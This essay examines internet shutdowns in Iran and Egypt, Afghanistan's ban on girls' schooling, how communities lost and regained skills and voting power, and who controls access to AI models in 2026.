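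Iran also has a domestic network, which can keep banks, government websites and local apps running when the country is cut off from the global internet. It had stayed up during earlier shutdowns, but this time it went down too. Landlines also failed in many places, as did even the special SIM cards that normally give approved users unrestricted access. People could no longer rely on a phone call to find out whether a relative was safe or where a crowd was gathering. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, from IODA, a monitoring project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, cites a report that the cut looked rushed because it took down services the government would probably have wanted to keep.

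| Iranian shutdown | Context | Approximate length | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Protests over fuel prices | 5 days | Domestic services, for most people |
| September 2022 | Protests over Mahsa Amini's death in custody | Nightly for 2 weeks | Fixed-line internet |
| June 2025 | War with Israel | 4 days, by IODA's count | Approved domestic services |
| January 2026 | Protests over prices and the currency | 10 days | Almost nothing at first |
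| February–May 2026 | War with the United States and Israel | Nearly 3 months | Domestic services, and full access for approved users |

Some services returned on 18 January, and most networks were reachable from abroad again by the 27th. But the government now allowed most people to use only approved websites and services, and traffic was about a quarter of its earlier level. On 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, the government cut the country off again and did not restore access until 26 May.

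A month later, people still found the internet slower than before and had trouble reaching Instagram and TikTok (Habibinia, 2026, *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*). By September, the government had restored international access to its level before the latest restrictions, according to *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета* on the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az. By then, Iran's first vice-president was criticising internet filtering as bad for the country's security.

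### Did the shutdown stop the protests?

The Iranian government survived the protests, but it also shot many protesters. Amnesty International's *Iran* records at least 28 killings by the authorities between 31 December and 3 January, before the national shutdown. Many more people were killed after that. By 12 February, a US-based human rights group had confirmed 7,002 deaths and was investigating more than 11,000 other cases.

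The shutdown and the worst of the killing began at almost the same time, so it is hard to say how much either did to end the protests. Someone who stayed at home on 10 January may have been unable to find out where to go, or afraid of being shot. The shutdown also stopped most of the videos and messages that outsiders would have used to estimate crowd sizes, so nobody has a good record of how turnout changed.

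The shutdown and the violence also affected each other. Amnesty International argues that the government cut the internet to hide its crimes, and security forces may shoot more freely when they expect no pictures to get out. People who could not hear about shootings in the next district may have walked into danger. If so, the shutdown mattered most because it made the violence easier to carry out and conceal, and less because of its effect on organising.

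Iran's 2022 protests offer a rough comparison with 2026. In 2022 the authorities cut only mobile internet, and only at night, for about 100 hours in total. Security forces killed hundreds of people, and protests went on for about three months. The nightly shutdowns alone evidently did not end the movement. But the government was less violent and restricted communication less in 2022 than in 2026, so comparing the two years cannot separate the effects of violence from those of disconnection.

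A long shutdown is also expensive for the government that imposes it. Iran's communications minister estimated that the one in early 2026 cost the economy $35.7 million a day. IODA thinks the government left fixed lines running in 2022 to limit such costs. Shopkeepers and office workers had some leverage over how long the country stayed offline because the economy needed them to be connected, but in January 2026 the government accepted the losses in order to stay in power.

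### Who stayed online

Some of the government's supporters could still post while most Iranians were offline. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* tracked 97 verified Iranian accounts on the social network X. Between 8 and 18 January, 64 of them published 1,368 posts. Most of the accounts belonged to journalists, academics and media outlets with links to the state, and many of the posts described the protesters as terrorists or foreign agents. During the wartime shutdown, 90 of the 97 published more than 40,000 posts.

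ASL19, a digital rights group, took its sample from a website that lists accounts known to have stayed online during shutdowns, so the figures don't measure what share of Iranians kept their access, but they do indicate that people abroad were hearing from a very unrepresentative group. The government's spokesperson, Fatemeh Mohajerani, said openly in March that access was going to those "who can better deliver the message".

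Businesses could also apply for better access. Under a trial scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, applicants had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed internet address and sign a promise not to "misuse" the connection. A merchant who needs the internet to order stock then has a new reason to stay away from protests, much as Russian workers with company flats had more to lose than those who got only a wage. Merchants had started the protests of December 2025, so the scheme could be more useful to the government than a blackout, which does more damage to the economy.

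### Egypt in 2011

President Hosni Mubarak's government cut off the internet and mobile phones across Egypt in the early hours of 28 January 2011, after three days of protests. That day the protests grew much larger and spread to many more places, and by evening the police had lost control of the streets. The government restored the internet on 2 February, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

In *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (2017), the political scientist Navid Hassanpour argues that the shutdown helped spread the protests. Losing their phones got the attention of people who had ignored politics. Others went outside to find out what was happening. Those who could not reach the main crowd in Tahrir Square, or did not know about it, gathered in their own neighbourhoods, and the police could not cover them all.

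Hassanpour's theory treats protest as a chain reaction. Slee (2011) explains that each person in the model joins once enough of the people around them are protesting, and that a few will protest whatever anyone else does. A made-up example shows how cutting communication could increase protest in such a model. Suppose 50 of a city's 1,000 people are protesting, including 10 of the 40 people on one street. A woman on that street will join if at least 20% of the people she knows about are protesting. While her phone works, she follows news from the whole city, where only 5% are protesting, and she stays at home. When it stops working, she knows only about her own street, where 25% are protesting, and she joins.

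The same shutdown could keep other people at home. A man on a quiet street might have joined if he had heard that 5% of the city was protesting, but during the shutdown he sees only his own street, where nobody is. In this model, whether a shutdown helps or hurts a protest depends on where the most committed people live and how cautious everyone else is.

Egypt is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because organisers had called for mass protests on 28 January before the government cut any communications. That day was a Friday, when millions of Egyptians gather at mosques for midday prayers and can set off together without phones. The protests would probably have grown that day even without the shutdown. Hassanpour (2012) saw similar signs of protests spreading out in Syria, but few foreign journalists were there to record them.

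Egyptians could keep protesting partly because they did not rely on the internet alone. Gerbaudo (2013) argues in *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'* that online activism worked together with in-person conversations, including those on the street. Neighbours, mosques and football supporters' clubs gave people ways to organise that the government could not turn off from one building.

Soldiers' willingness to shoot is a better explanation for why the protests in Egypt and Iran ended so differently than ties through mosques, bazaars and neighbours, because Iran had those ties too. Police killed most of the about 850 people who died during Egypt's 18-day uprising, but the army did not try to clear the streets by mass killing. Spreading a protest across many places makes it harder to police, but gives people much less protection from forces prepared to kill thousands.

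### Why the effect is hard to measure

Protests have often continued through internet shutdowns. Quartz's *Why do African governments shut down the internet* reports that some of the largest increases in demonstrations in Sudan came while the government was restricting social media. It also reports that demands for Algeria's President Abdelaziz Bouteflika to leave office grew stronger while his government was cutting internet access in some places. Jan Rydzak, who has studied shutdowns in Africa and India, told Quartz there was "very little evidence that turning off access is effective at all".

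That is a fair summary, but a lack of evidence that shutdowns work doesn't show that they fail. Rydzak has also said that a shutdown is rarely followed by "a complete drop-off" in protests (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Ranking Digital Rights study finds internet shutdowns amid civil unrest ineffective*), but a shutdown could halve the number of protests without ending them. Rydzak and his colleagues found no evidence that shutdowns in Africa worked, but could not show that they caused the unrest that followed.

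The effect of a shutdown on protests is hard to measure because governments usually cut access when they expect trouble. Suppose a city has 10 protests one week and 20 the next, and the government then shuts off the internet. In the third week there are 30. There might have been 40 without the shutdown, so it may have reduced protests even though the number rose. On the other hand, most waves of protest end eventually, so a government that acts at the peak may take credit for a decline that would have happened anyway. Journalists also hear about fewer protests when the phones are down, which can make a shutdown look more effective than it was.

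A convincing study needs people to gain or lose their connection for reasons unrelated to politics. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) uses lightning, which damages phone masts. It divides Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and covers 1998 to 2012, when mobile phones were spreading quickly. Coverage grew more slowly in squares with more lightning. Before mobile phones arrived, those squares were no more or less prone to protest than others, so lightning probably affected protest only through phones.

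Manacorda and Tesei found that mobile coverage made no difference to protest on average, but increased it during economic downturns. When a country's economic growth fell by 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8% to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. The difference was largest in cities, in undemocratic countries and where the government controlled the press. Most of the phones could do little more than make calls and send texts, and internet access did not explain the result.

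They also used surveys to find out why phones mattered. When the share of a country's people who protested rose by 10 percentage points, each person's chance of protesting rose by about 6.5 points, and people with phones seemed to respond more strongly. This suggests that phones increase protest partly by letting people know that others will come. Hassanpour's idea is the opposite, that people may be bolder when they know less about the wider city, but both effects could be real in different places.

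These results give a government some reason to think that a shutdown during an economic crisis, like Iran's, would reduce protest. But the African study cannot show how people react to a sudden cut. The areas in the study gained coverage over years, and people there had always lived without it before. A sudden cut takes phone service away from people who have arranged their lives around it, and it also shows everyone that the government is frightened.

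### Girls' schools in Afghanistan

A shutdown leaves people with the skills they already have, but a ban on education prevents them from acquiring new ones. That is why many slaveholding American states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. After the Taliban took power in Afghanistan in August 2021, they reopened secondary schools for boys only. They promised to readmit girls in March 2022, but sent them home the day they returned. In December 2022 they closed the universities to women, and two years later they closed the courses that trained women as nurses and midwives.

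UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated in March 2025 that the ban had kept 2.2 million girls out of secondary school, and that the number would pass 4 million if the ban lasted until 2030. A girl who was 12 when the Taliban returned is now about 17 and may never have had a lesson beyond primary school. The ban is an extreme form of never-skilling, and the girls affected know very well what they have lost.

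In the first months after the takeover, women marched in Kabul and other cities to demand work, education and a part in government. Taliban forces beat protesters, fired into the air and later took several organisers from their homes. Women then moved many of their protests indoors, often covering their faces, and posted photographs and videos online. After an August 2024 law treated a woman's voice in public as something to conceal, women in Afghanistan and abroad posted videos of themselves singing.

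Many of the women who led these protests had been students, teachers, journalists or officials before 2021, while girls could still go to secondary school and university. They already knew how to write a statement, speak to a crowd and contact foreign reporters. Some have since fled the country, and those who remain are getting older. A girl can learn to organise without finishing school, but she will find it harder to read a law or keep accounts, and she will meet fewer people outside her family. The ban's effect on women's ability to act politically is therefore likely to grow for years, even if the Taliban arrest nobody else.

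Public opinion has not protected the girls. In a survey published in 2025 by UN Women, the United Nations agency for women's rights, more than nine in ten Afghan adults supported girls' right to education, including large majorities of rural men. But Afghans who object cannot vote the Taliban out. Women have also lost much of their leverage as workers, because the Taliban have barred them from most government jobs and from working for aid organisations. The Taliban have let many women keep working in hospitals and girls' primary schools, which still need them, but the ban on training leaves nobody to replace these women when they retire.

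Some girls keep studying in secret. Former teachers and older students hold classes in private houses, sometimes describing them as sewing or religious lessons. Afghans abroad and foreign universities teach online, and Begum TV, a channel based in Paris, broadcasts school lessons by satellite. Nobody knows how many girls these classes reach, because the teachers have to hide. A girl needs a smartphone, electricity and mobile data to study online, and many families cannot afford them. Even if she finishes a course, few employers in Afghanistan are allowed to hire her.

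Online classes also depend on a connection that the Taliban control. In September 2025 they cut fibre-optic internet in several provinces, and a provincial spokesman said this was to prevent immorality. On 29 September almost the whole country lost the internet and most phone service for about two days. Online lessons stopped, but so did many banks, flights and government offices. Taliban officials denied banning the internet and blamed old cables. They have never fully explained why service returned, although they clearly needed it themselves. Access Now counted four shutdowns in Afghanistan that year. Classes in private houses could continue without the internet, but they had always been small, and a teacher without a working phone could not easily warn her pupils if the Taliban were coming.

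## Can a people recover skills and political power after losing them?

Afghanistan's secret classes depend on women who went to school before the ban. If those women leave or die before training anyone else, girls will have to find teachers elsewhere. Similarly, the Inuit of north-western Greenland once had nobody who could build a kayak and had to relearn the skill from visitors. Black Americans in the South had the harder task of recovering political power. They gained literacy and political office after slavery, then lost almost all their political power while literacy was still rising. They regained much of that power in the 1960s.

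### How a group loses a skill

A group loses a skill when its learners keep ending up worse than the people they learned from. The anthropologist Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, describes this with a simple model. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most people fall short, but now and then somebody does better than the model by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies that person instead. The average skill then changes in each generation by

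−α + β(ε + ln N).

Here α (alpha) is how far learners typically fall short of the person they copy, and β (beta) is how widely their attempts vary. N is the number of learners, ln N is its natural logarithm, and ε (epsilon) is a constant of about 0.577. The next generation copies only the best attempt, which is likely to be better when attempts vary more or the group is larger.

The skill improves if the whole expression is above zero, which means that

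β(ε + ln N) > α, so ln N > α/β − ε, so N > exp(α/β − ε).

If α/β is 7, the smallest group that can improve the skill is exp(6.423), or about 616 people. The minimum is 84 people for an easier skill with a ratio of 5, and about 4,550 for a harder one with a ratio of 9. If β is 1 and α is 7, a group of 1,000 gains about 0.49 units of skill per generation, while a group of 400 loses about 0.43, even if its members are just as clever and try just as hard.

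Henrich built the model to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years or so. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period. Both changes fit the model, in which a shrinking group loses its hardest skills first and may go on improving the easy ones.

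Critics dispute both the model and the history. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* reports an objection from the anthropologist Dwight Read, who pointed to small populations that maintain very complex technologies. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues argue that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best craftsman available. They also argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one took little more than breaking a bone and rubbing the end on something rough, and Tasmanians went on making baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. The model also leaves out the possibility that a group that loses its best teachers can practise more.

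Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that learning from parents makes little difference to the argument. If people copy their parents most of the time and the best person only occasionally, the skill changes more slowly, but the minimum group size stays the same. This answers the objection unless people copy only their parents.

The evidence from other societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only two of them linked larger populations to more complex culture. Henrich and colleagues reply that most of the other studies should have counted everyone who shares knowledge, including people in neighbouring groups. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory much harder to test. The experimental results are mixed too. Henrich and colleagues cite some experiments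 in which larger groups kept complex skills better. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes improved over the generations when people could study one earlier plane, but not when they could study two or four, perhaps because several designs were too much to remember.

A figure like 616 is therefore unreliable. The model is still useful because it distinguishes the size of a population from the number of people learning a skill from one another, N. If only 300 people in a country of 50 million still learn to do a job by hand, N for that job is 300.

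### The kayaks of north-western Greenland

The Inughuit, also called the Polar Inuit, live farther north than any other Indigenous people. By the middle of the nineteenth century they had no kayaks, bows or leisters (pronged fishing spears). They could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught few of the char in their streams. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) reports that the Inughuit remembered the tools but did not know how to make them.

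Boyd and colleagues think an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older people who had the knowledge, and that the survivors had no kayak to copy because custom required them to bury the dead with their belongings. That date is probably too late. *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region* (LeMoine and Darwent 2016) dates the loss to before the Inughuit first met Europeans in 1818. *The Morris Bay Kayak* (Walls, Knudsen and Larsen 2016) concludes from radiocarbon dates for a kayak found in 1921 that people in the area had used kayaks until shortly before the colonial period. According to *Living on the Edge* (LeMoine, Kaplan and Darwent 2016), an earlier epidemic remains the most likely cause, but the historian Kenn Harper writes that the reasons are unknown.

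The skills came back with a group of Inuit from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada. Harper writes in *Taissumani, July 10* that their leader, a shaman called Qillarsuaq, had fled north years earlier after killing a man. In 1853 Qillarsuaq met a British naval captain and his Greenlandic interpreter, who probably told him that other Inuit lived farther on. He set out in about 1859 with 50 or 60 people. At least 24 turned back, but the rest reached Greenland in the 1860s and taught the Inughuit to make kayaks and bows again. The new kayaks were broad, like those of Baffin Island, which suggests that the Inughuit copied their visitors' design rather than recovering their own from memory. A century later, about 38% of the Inughuit could trace some ancestry to the newcomers.

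Ingenuity alone had not been enough for the Inughuit to bring back the kayak. *Of Skin and Bones* (Vitale and Grønnow, 2024) examines each part of a dog sled that an Inughuit hunter traded away in 1818. Its maker had lashed together 89 pieces of bone, antler and ivory, many of them salvaged from older sleds. Someone with that skill could presumably have built a kayak if somebody had shown them how.

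The sled also suggests that the Inughuit lacked materials as well as knowledge. Its maker used so much bone because they had hardly any wood, having lost touch with the groups that used to trade it. Kayak frames and bows are also easier to make from wood. By the 1860s, whalers and explorers were bringing timber, so Qillarsuaq's people may have arrived just when the skills they taught had become easier to use.

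### Learning to read under slavery

State legislatures in the American South set out to stop enslaved people from learning to read and write. In 1830, North Carolina's legislature banned teaching them to do so on the grounds that it tended "to excite dissatisfaction in their minds, and to produce insurrection and rebellion". White people who broke the law could be fined or imprisoned, and free Black people could also be whipped. The law still allowed enslaved people to be taught arithmetic, which was useful to slaveholders.

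Some enslaved people learned to read anyway. Frederick Douglass, who later escaped from Maryland and became a leading abolitionist, had his first lessons from his master's wife in Baltimore. Her husband stopped them, saying that reading would "forever unfit him to be a slave". Douglass then got lessons from white boys in the street, and a few years later he was secretly teaching more than forty people on Sundays. In Savannah, Susie King Taylor went to a school in the home of a free Black widow, and wrapped her books in paper to hide them from the police. Taylor was 13 or 14 when Union forces reached the Georgia coast in 1862, and within months she was running a school for freed children.

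Historians usually estimate that only 5% to 10% of enslaved people could read by 1860, but that was several hundred thousand people across the South, and some free Black people could read too. After the war, an inspector for the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency for former slaves, found at least 500 schools that Black southerners had started for themselves. Northern missionary societies sent more teachers, and the Bureau paid for buildings. The census classed about 80% of Black Americans aged 14 and over as illiterate in 1870, 57% in 1890 and 31% in 1910.

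### Winning office and losing it

Black men gained political power faster than they gained literacy. In 1867 Congress put most of the defeated South under military rule and ordered the states to let Black men vote. About 700,000 registered that year. The historian Eric Foner estimates that around 2,000 Black men held public office in the following decade, including 16 members of Congress. Most of the officeholders whose literacy is known could read and write, but most of the people who voted for them could not.

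These officials changed what governments did. In *Do Black Politicians Matter?* (2020), the economist Trevon Logan estimates that each additional Black official raised a county's tax revenue by 20 cents per person, more than an hour's wage. Counties with Black officials also had a smaller literacy gap between Black and white people. To separate cause from effect, Logan used the fact that more Black officials emerged where more free Black people had lived before the war. This method could mislead if those places differed in other ways. The pattern also suggests how much it mattered that some people already had education and experience.

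The extra tax revenue disappeared when Reconstruction, the period of federal intervention, ended in 1877. White paramilitary groups had been attacking Black voters and officials for years. In 1871 President Ulysses Grant sent troops against the Ku Klux Klan in South Carolina, and they largely broke it there within about a year. But northern voters grew tired of the effort. In 1873 white attackers killed at least 60 Black men, and perhaps 150, at Colfax, Louisiana, and the Supreme Court later threw out the few convictions. In 1877 the government withdrew the last troops protecting Republican state governments in the South.

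Most freed people also had no land. In January 1865 General William Sherman set aside the islands south of Charleston and a strip of the coast for them, but President Andrew Johnson gave most of it back to the former owners later that year. Many families became sharecroppers, who farmed a landlord's fields in return for part of the crop, often half. They bought food and seed on credit against the harvest, usually from the landlord or a local merchant, and a bad year could leave them in debt. A landlord could therefore punish a sharecropper for voting by refusing credit or evicting the family.

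Even so, many Black men went on voting through the 1880s, and southern states began passing laws to stop them. South Carolina required a separate ballot box for each office from 1882, so a voter who could not read the labels might put his ballots in the wrong boxes and lose his votes. Several states adopted the secret ballot. It protected farm workers in Chile, who had to be literate to register, but it shut out many Black men in the South because they could no longer hand in a ready-printed party ticket and had to read a list of names. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 added a poll tax of two dollars a year and a test, judged by white officials, in which voters had to read or explain part of the constitution.

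In *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (2012), the economist Suresh Naidu compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, where only one state had introduced a poll tax or literacy test. Each of these restrictions lowered total turnout by 8% to 22%. That figure includes white voters, so turnout among Black voters must have fallen much more. Black schools in the affected counties had 10% to 23% fewer teachers per child as a result, but there was no clear change in white schools. Land values rose, whereas in Chile they fell when landlords lost control of their workers' votes.

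Naidu's estimates leave out the effects of earlier violence, and several measures together could have a far greater effect. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896. In 1898 it adopted a new constitution with literacy and property tests, and exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers could vote before 1867, nearly all of whom were white. By 1904 it had 1,342 registered Black voters. Black literacy was rising quickly at the time, so a lack of skill cannot explain the collapse.

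### The Citizenship Schools

Black southerners regained the vote slowly. About 3% of Black adults in the South were registered to vote in 1940, and only about 29% were in 1960, although the Supreme Court had ruled in 1944 that the Democratic Party could not keep Black people out of its primaries.

Johns Island, near Charleston, is one of the islands that Sherman had set aside. In the 1950s Esau Jenkins ran a bus that took islanders to their jobs in the city. South Carolinians who didn't own enough property had to read and write a section of the state constitution to vote, so Jenkins taught the constitution to his passengers on the way. One of them, Alice Wine, memorised her section without being able to read it and asked him for proper lessons.

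Jenkins took the idea to the Highlander Folk School in Tennessee, which trained union and civil rights organisers. Its director of workshops, Septima Clark, had started teaching on Johns Island in 1916. She had lost her job in Charleston in 1956 because the state had banned its employees from belonging to the NAACP, the main civil rights organisation, and she refused to leave it. Highlander lent the islanders money for a building. They held classes in the back and opened a cooperative shop at the front so that white neighbours would not suspect anything.

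The first class, of 14 adults, met in January 1957, when there was less farm work. Their teacher was Clark's cousin Bernice Robinson, a beautician who had never taught. She began by asking the students what they wanted to learn. They wanted to write their names, read the Bible, fill in money orders and order from catalogues, so she taught them those things as well as the registration form and the constitution. Robinson and later teachers also taught civic skills that a literacy test does not measure, by talking with their students about what local officials did and how to get a road paved or a school improved.

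Most of the first students registered to vote, though accounts differ on how many. Neighbouring islands soon wanted classes of their own. When the state of Tennessee closed Highlander in 1961, the programme moved to the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, Martin Luther King's organisation. Clark, Dorothy Cotton and Andrew Young then trained teachers in week-long courses at a former mission school for freed people in Dorchester, Georgia. The trainees were farmers, dressmakers and others their neighbours trusted. They went home to start classes in kitchens, churches and beauty parlours.

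By Clark's count, there were 897 Citizenship Schools between 1957 and 1970. She also wrote that about 10,000 people trained as teachers in the four years after 1962, and that almost 700,000 Black southerners registered to vote in that time. But several organisations were registering voters in those years, and nobody compared similar places with and without classes, so we can't tell how many people registered because of the schools. There is better evidence that the schools trained many local leaders. Fannie Lou Hamer, a Mississippi sharecropper who became one of the movement's best-known speakers, taught in the programme. Young was elected to Congress from Georgia in 1972. He and Barbara Jordan of Texas, elected the same year, were the first Black members from the South since 1901.

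### What did recovery require?

Classes did little for registration where officials were determined to fail Black applicants. The fund that paid for much of the South's voter registration work cut off most of its money to Mississippi in 1963 because so few people there were managing to register. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 then suspended literacy tests in most of the Deep South and let the federal government send its own officials to register voters. The share of Black adults registered in Mississippi rose from under 7% before the act to about 60% in 1967. Literacy could not have risen that fast, so registrars, rather than illiteracy, had kept most of these people from voting.

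Local organisers still mattered after 1965. The Southern Regional Council, a civil rights research group, found that registration was highest in counties that had both federal registrars and a local campaign. The new voters also gained state money for their counties. Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington report in *Valuing the Vote* (2014) that after literacy tests ended, states sent more money to counties with larger Black populations, compared with similar counties in southern states that had never had the tests.

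People who led the early campaigns often had incomes that white employers could not cut off. Jenkins owned his bus, and Robinson's customers were Black. Hamer had no such protection, and the owner of the plantation where she had worked for 18 years evicted her on the day she tried to register to vote. In Fayette County, Tennessee, white landowners evicted hundreds of sharecropping families in 1960 after Black residents began registering. Some of the families lived in tents on land owned by Shepard Towles, a Black farmer, and the federal government sued the white landowners. In Holmes County, Mississippi, many of the first people who tried to register in 1963 owned farms that a New Deal programme had helped Black tenants buy around 1940. These cases support McMann's argument about economic autonomy.

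Black churches gave the civil rights movement meeting places that its opponents did not own. Members paid the minister, so he had no outside employer who could sack him for activism. This protection was limited, because white supremacists burned or bombed dozens of churches and some ministers kept theirs closed to organisers out of fear.

Federal protection, which had lapsed for almost ninety years, was the hardest support to obtain. Millions of Black southerners had moved north since 1910, and in close elections their votes could decide who became president. Pictures of police beating marchers also embarrassed the United States abroad during the Cold War. In the South, Black people had leverage as customers. For instance, they made up most of the passengers on Montgomery's buses and boycotted them for over a year.

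Black southerners were losing leverage as farm workers, however, in the same years that they were regaining the vote. Machines picked very little of the South's cotton in 1945 and nearly all of it by 1970, so planters needed less Black labour. This counts against the strongest version of the leverage argument, that people cannot gain rights once the powerful stop needing their work. But the wider American economy still needed Black workers, and displaced cotton pickers could look for jobs in cities such as Chicago.

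### If every group lost the skill at once

The Inughuit and Black southerners both had help from people who had never lost the skills or political power they were trying to recover. If many societies came to rely on the same AI systems and stopped practising the same skills, there might be no one like Qillarsuaq left to teach those skills again.

Ordinary civic skills would probably survive better than kayak-building did. Robinson, who had no training as a teacher, taught adults enough in a couple of months to pass a literacy test, and people can get better at running meetings by running them. In Henrich's terms, these skills are fairly easy to copy, so even a few practitioners could preserve them. Books and recordings would also help, and AI tutors might too, as long as people had access to them. Skills that take years of supervised practice, such as auditing a government's accounts, would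 be harder to rebuild from written instructions.

Protection would be harder to replace. The federal government could overrule Mississippi's registrars because its power did not depend on Mississippi's planters. If a national government no longer needed its people, they would have to look abroad for a stronger ally, but outside pressure often fails. Foreign governments have withheld money and recognition from the Taliban since 2021, but Afghan girls still cannot go to secondary school.

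## Who controls access to advanced AI, and what would citizens lose without it?

AI tutors might help people relearn lost skills, but only while people have access to them. Most people use AI through a company's app, so a company or a government can cut off their access. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

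### What access depends on

Suppose a tenant in Leeds asks a chatbot to explain an eviction notice. Her question travels over the internet to the company that runs the app. That company may pass it to another company's model, which runs on chips in a data centre that a third company may own. If she uses the app a lot, she will probably have to pay. Anyone who controls one of these steps can stop her getting an answer.

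Chips are the hardest part of AI to replace. A single foundry in Taiwan makes the chips behind almost all AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Governments also decide who may use the chips. On 19 November 2026, the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without having to import them.

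Companies that run data centres can turn away particular customers. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Withdrawing access can therefore protect people as well as silence them. Payment companies can also restrict access. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022, Russians could no longer use their local cards for foreign subscriptions, even if they opposed the war. A government can block every online service at once by shutting down the internet.

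### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government acted against Fable 5 after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Companies that resold access then had to cut off their own customers. Vercel, which connects apps to many models, told users in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" the model would return. The model returned on 1 July, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards and the government lifted its controls. Bove (2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

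Nobody lost AI altogether, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models still worked. A second law firm, Steptoe, concluded in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* that organisations should avoid letting anything critical depend on one model.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and says companies now need to consider whether to check their users' nationality. Such checks would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans in June, but they would also make it easier to cut off one group in future. A government that has to switch off a service for everyone will anger its own supporters and businesses, but it will meet much less resistance if it can cut off only foreigners or members of a banned party.

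An earlier case gives some idea of the harm from suddenly losing access to AI. In March 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Many Italians seem to have looked for ways around the block. But ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people had yet forgotten how to work without it.

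### Renting a model or running one

People can run an open-weight model on their own computer or rent it from a hosting company. If one host refuses them, another may offer the same model.

| | Closed model, rented from its developer | Open-weight model, rented from a host | Open-weight model on your own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop you using it? | The developer | The host, though others may offer the same model | Nobody, without reaching the computer |
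| Who may see your questions? | The developer | The host | People with access to the computer |
| What do you need? | A connection and usually a payment | A connection and usually a payment | Suitable hardware and someone to maintain it |

Privacy matters to people organising against a government. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company keeps what users type into its Fable models for 30 days by default to check for misuse. A government might demand those records. An activist who runs a model on her own laptop avoids that risk. The model also works during an internet shutdown, although it cannot look up current news.

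However, the best open-weight models are far too large for a laptop. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the trained parameters of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that anyone can now deploy it independently. Even compressed, the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes, according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026). Just holding it would take 44 top gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. For the previous version, Kimi K3, Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised chips, according to the cloud company Hyperstack. A university or a large city could afford that many, but not a tenants' association.

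Smaller models run on cheaper machines but are less capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models on an index of general ability. In September 2026, the best open-weight model of any size was three points behind the leading closed one. The best that could run on a single server was ten points behind, and the best for a single graphics chip was 23 points behind. A small model can still be enough for a narrow job. Mozilla describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal.

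Running a model also takes skill. When Mozilla surveyed 1,411 software developers about open models, 27% named the cost of computing as a major problem, 24% named maintenance and 23% named complex deployment. Only 12% had no major problems. Mozilla promotes open-source software, so it had little reason to exaggerate these difficulties. Money does not remove them. In an earlier edition of the survey, large companies were only slightly more successful than small ones at getting open models into regular use (57% compared with 53%), according to Business Standard (2026). Volunteers without a programmer among them would probably have to rent access to a model that someone else runs.

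### What people can use in late 2026

Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available to paying customers, but its safeguards send many biology and cybersecurity questions to less capable models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the other form, which has fewer safeguards in those two fields and is open only to security teams and life scientists the company has vetted.

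Most citizens would gain little from Mythos, because few political tasks involve finding flaws in software or designing proteins. But a group that protects journalists' phones from government spyware, for example, might need Mythos to find such flaws, and it would have to ask a company for access.

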